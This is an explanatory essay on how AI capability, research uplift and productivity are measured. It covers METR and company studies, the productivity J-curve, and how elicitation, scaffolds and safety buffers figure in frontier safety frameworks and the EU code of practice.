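Most people use a model by working with it, but few tests include a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with human participants. They had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

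This compares two models with a human complement included. It does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and one task is too few to generalise from.

It has become difficult to compare work done with AI to work done without it. METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20 per cent slower in early 2025, and began a larger trial that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the larger trial's data. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably those whom AI helped least, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

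METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt figures that high. It also distinguishes between the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new ones and the gain in value, which can differ greatly.

In a made-up example, an analyst used to spend eight hours a day on two reports, each worth 4 units. With AI each report takes one hour, a fourfold speed-up, but the firm still needs only two. The analyst spends the other six hours on charts that would have taken 60 hours by hand, a tenfold speed-up, but the charts are worth only 4 units in total. Both speed-ups are correct, but the firm's gain is the rise in the value of the day's work, from 8 units to 12, or 1.5 times.

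### Changes in how firms work

AI companies have had the most opportunity to reorganise around their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and write more code and run more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People there still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

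Anthropic reports that its contributors add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, rather than eight times as productive.

A METR team also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, according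 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official statistics may be misleading while firms adapt to a new technology. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in training, software and new procedures. National accounts record the cost of the staff who do this work but miss much of what they produce, so measured productivity falls. Later, the new procedures raise output, and the accounts count the increase as productivity growth because they left out much of the investment behind it. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

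Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the firm has produced a new method worth 10 units. The next year everyone returns to production, output rises to 115 units, and measured productivity rises by 28 per cent. If the accounts had counted the new method as output in the redesign year, the rise would have been 15 per cent.

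Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted hidden investments connected with computers and software. The J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises, is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because of weak early statistics. But an early dip is poor evidence of a later boom, since a firm that redesigns its work around a useless technology will also record one.

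Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. Test scores mainly measure progress in methods. Adoption depends on how quickly people, firms and laws change, which is why rebuilding factories around electric motors took decades. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

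Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did better in tests than at giving early warning.

The main objection is that AI needs fewer physical changes than electricity did. A firm can start using a new model the day it comes out, and agents can write some of the software that connects it to the firm's records. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, but firms can buy AI without reorganising around it. Adoption will probably be fast in software and slow in hospitals, so a single adoption date for the whole economy won't be very useful.

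### When clear scoring makes a model look too good

Leaving out complements makes test scores too low as forecasts, but the choice of tasks makes them too high. Testers prefer tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI companies prefer the same tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Models therefore improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

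METR tried to measure this difference in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

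Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, even though METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar". That was still an improvement on a year earlier, when models had been "clearly below the bar".

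These judgments can also be unreliable, because the few experts who rate each piece of work may disagree or prefer designs like their own. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's records of its own research give a more practical measure. Without help, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Results varied widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

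We can compare this roughly with METR's time horizons if we assume that the odds of failure rise in proportion to a task's length. Agents that complete 46 per cent of three-hour tasks should then complete half of the tasks that take about two and a half hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27-hour horizon, though the models and tasks differ.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates from test scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work.

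The size of Naam's gap depends heavily on how many of the companies' tasks were impossible, an objection critics have also raised. Under the same assumption about failure, a model that completes half of all 20-hour tasks should complete 80 per cent of 5-hour tasks. If 15 per cent of the tasks are impossible for any agent, perhaps because a file is missing or the request is unclear, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time falls to 1.25 hours. If 19 per cent are impossible, it falls to 15 minutes, and at 20 per cent or more the model can't reach an 80 per cent success rate at any length. The gap still matters to anyone who wants to rely on an agent, because real work includes impossible tasks, but it may have more to do with the tasks than with the model.

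METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' software repairs that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. If they had rejected half of GPT-4 Turbo's successful repairs in SWE-agent, about 6 per cent of its attempts would have been usable, still well above its score of 1.31 per cent without tools. Leaving out tools was therefore a larger error in 2024 than counting repairs that maintainers would reject. In 2026 Claude Opus 5, with a command line, passed 97 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tests. If maintainers rejected half of those repairs too, the score would overstate its usable work by a factor of two. The rejection rate may be lower for newer models, and an agent could fix some of the rejected repairs after feedback.

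### Remedies and their costs

The table matches each remedy to the question it answers best.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed scaffold | Comparison | May favour the model it was designed around |
| Several models in several scaffolds | Comparison of similar models | Cost |
| Best of several scaffolds | Ceiling | The winner is partly lucky |
| Larger token budgets | Ceiling | Cost, and little benefit on some tasks |
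| Trials with people | Forecast of usefulness | Slow, and hard to run without AI as a baseline |
| Retesting after release | Checking a forecast or ceiling | The model is already in use |
| Safety buffer | Forecast of danger | Nobody knows how large it should be |

Testing five models in one scaffold on 500 tasks takes 2,500 attempts, which cost roughly $4,600 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 each. Testing the same models in four scaffolds, with three runs of each combination, costs about $55,000. The extra spending is worthwhile when models have similar scores, because their order may depend on the scaffold, but it is mostly wasted when one model is far ahead.

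Reporting the best score from several scaffolds gives a better estimate of a ceiling but biases it slightly upward. If the scaffolds are equally good and reruns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of three scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 2.3 points. Rerunning the top-scoring scaffold and reporting only the new score removes the bias.

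A larger token budget lets an agent work longer or try again. A model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of attempts should have a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a more than 99 per cent chance in a hundred. But the cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, and somebody still has to pick out the correct answer. More tokens can also make almost no difference, as METR found when it gave Claude Code four times its usual budget.

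Testing people with each new model may cost less than expected. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. One example is building a simple interpreter for a programming language, which might take 80 hours without AI. The estimated cost is about $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in AI research or cybersecurity. Because some developers refuse to work without AI, the proposal relies on estimates of how long the tasks would take without it, and any error in those estimates carries over into the result.

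Retesting lets evaluators measure a model's capabilities instead of forecasting them. If a new scaffold makes a model dangerous, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards. Those measures don't work on weights people have already downloaded, so developers who plan to release a model's weights need to account for later improvements before they do.

A safety buffer is a way to do that. Davidson and colleagues proposed it alongside their compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute. Suppose a developer believes that a model trained with compute D would be dangerous, and that new tools and techniques before the next test could be worth a multiplier of G. The developer should then add safeguards, or stop training larger models, once compute reaches

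D / G.

If G is 5, a model needs safeguards when it reaches a fifth of the dangerous level. Two techniques that each have a G of 5 would have a combined G of 25 if their effects multiplied fully, but the effects may overlap.

The right size for the buffer, G, is very uncertain because the surveyed gains varied so widely. Setting it too high delays harmless models, and setting it too low fails to protect anybody. A buffer also works badly for abilities that a model of any size lacks without a tool, such as using a website, so testers have to supply the tool.

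### What safety frameworks and the EU code require

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a numerical buffer. The company would test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from tools and further training. It aimed for its tests to give warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, which left a factor of only 1.5 (6 / 4) for other improvements. Most of the individual techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, so the buffer depended heavily on the three-monthly tests.

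Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to consider the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally whether better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests. The policy had no fixed buffer, but six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation triggered a new assessment.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It correctly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says the company aims to give models suitable scaffolds, and it sets alert thresholds meant to warn evaluators before a model reaches a dangerous level. If progress outpaces that safety buffer, the company may test more often or change the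 thresholds.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the law calls models with systemic risk. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. This elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could do, and must use tools and scaffolds equivalent to those the company expects people to use.

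The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and improvements after the test. Signatories must update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools or can use more computing power to answer. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

These rules deal sensibly with ceilings and with forecasts of danger, but they don't specify amounts. The EU code doesn't say how wide the margin should be, and "state-of-the-art" elicitation depends on what other companies do. A company that tries three scaffolds and one that tries thirty could both claim to comply. The rules also don't require anyone to predict how useful a model will be. That is reasonable for safety rules, but it means forecasters can't rely on the resulting reports to predict usefulness.

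Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend watching what happens inside AI companies as well as testing models. They propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget it spends on computing instead of people. Such measures automatically reflect the effect of complements, because they record how people use models together with what they have built around them. But they are available later than test results, and companies may not want to publish them.

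Anthropic's policy now includes a threshold of this kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. A model reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.
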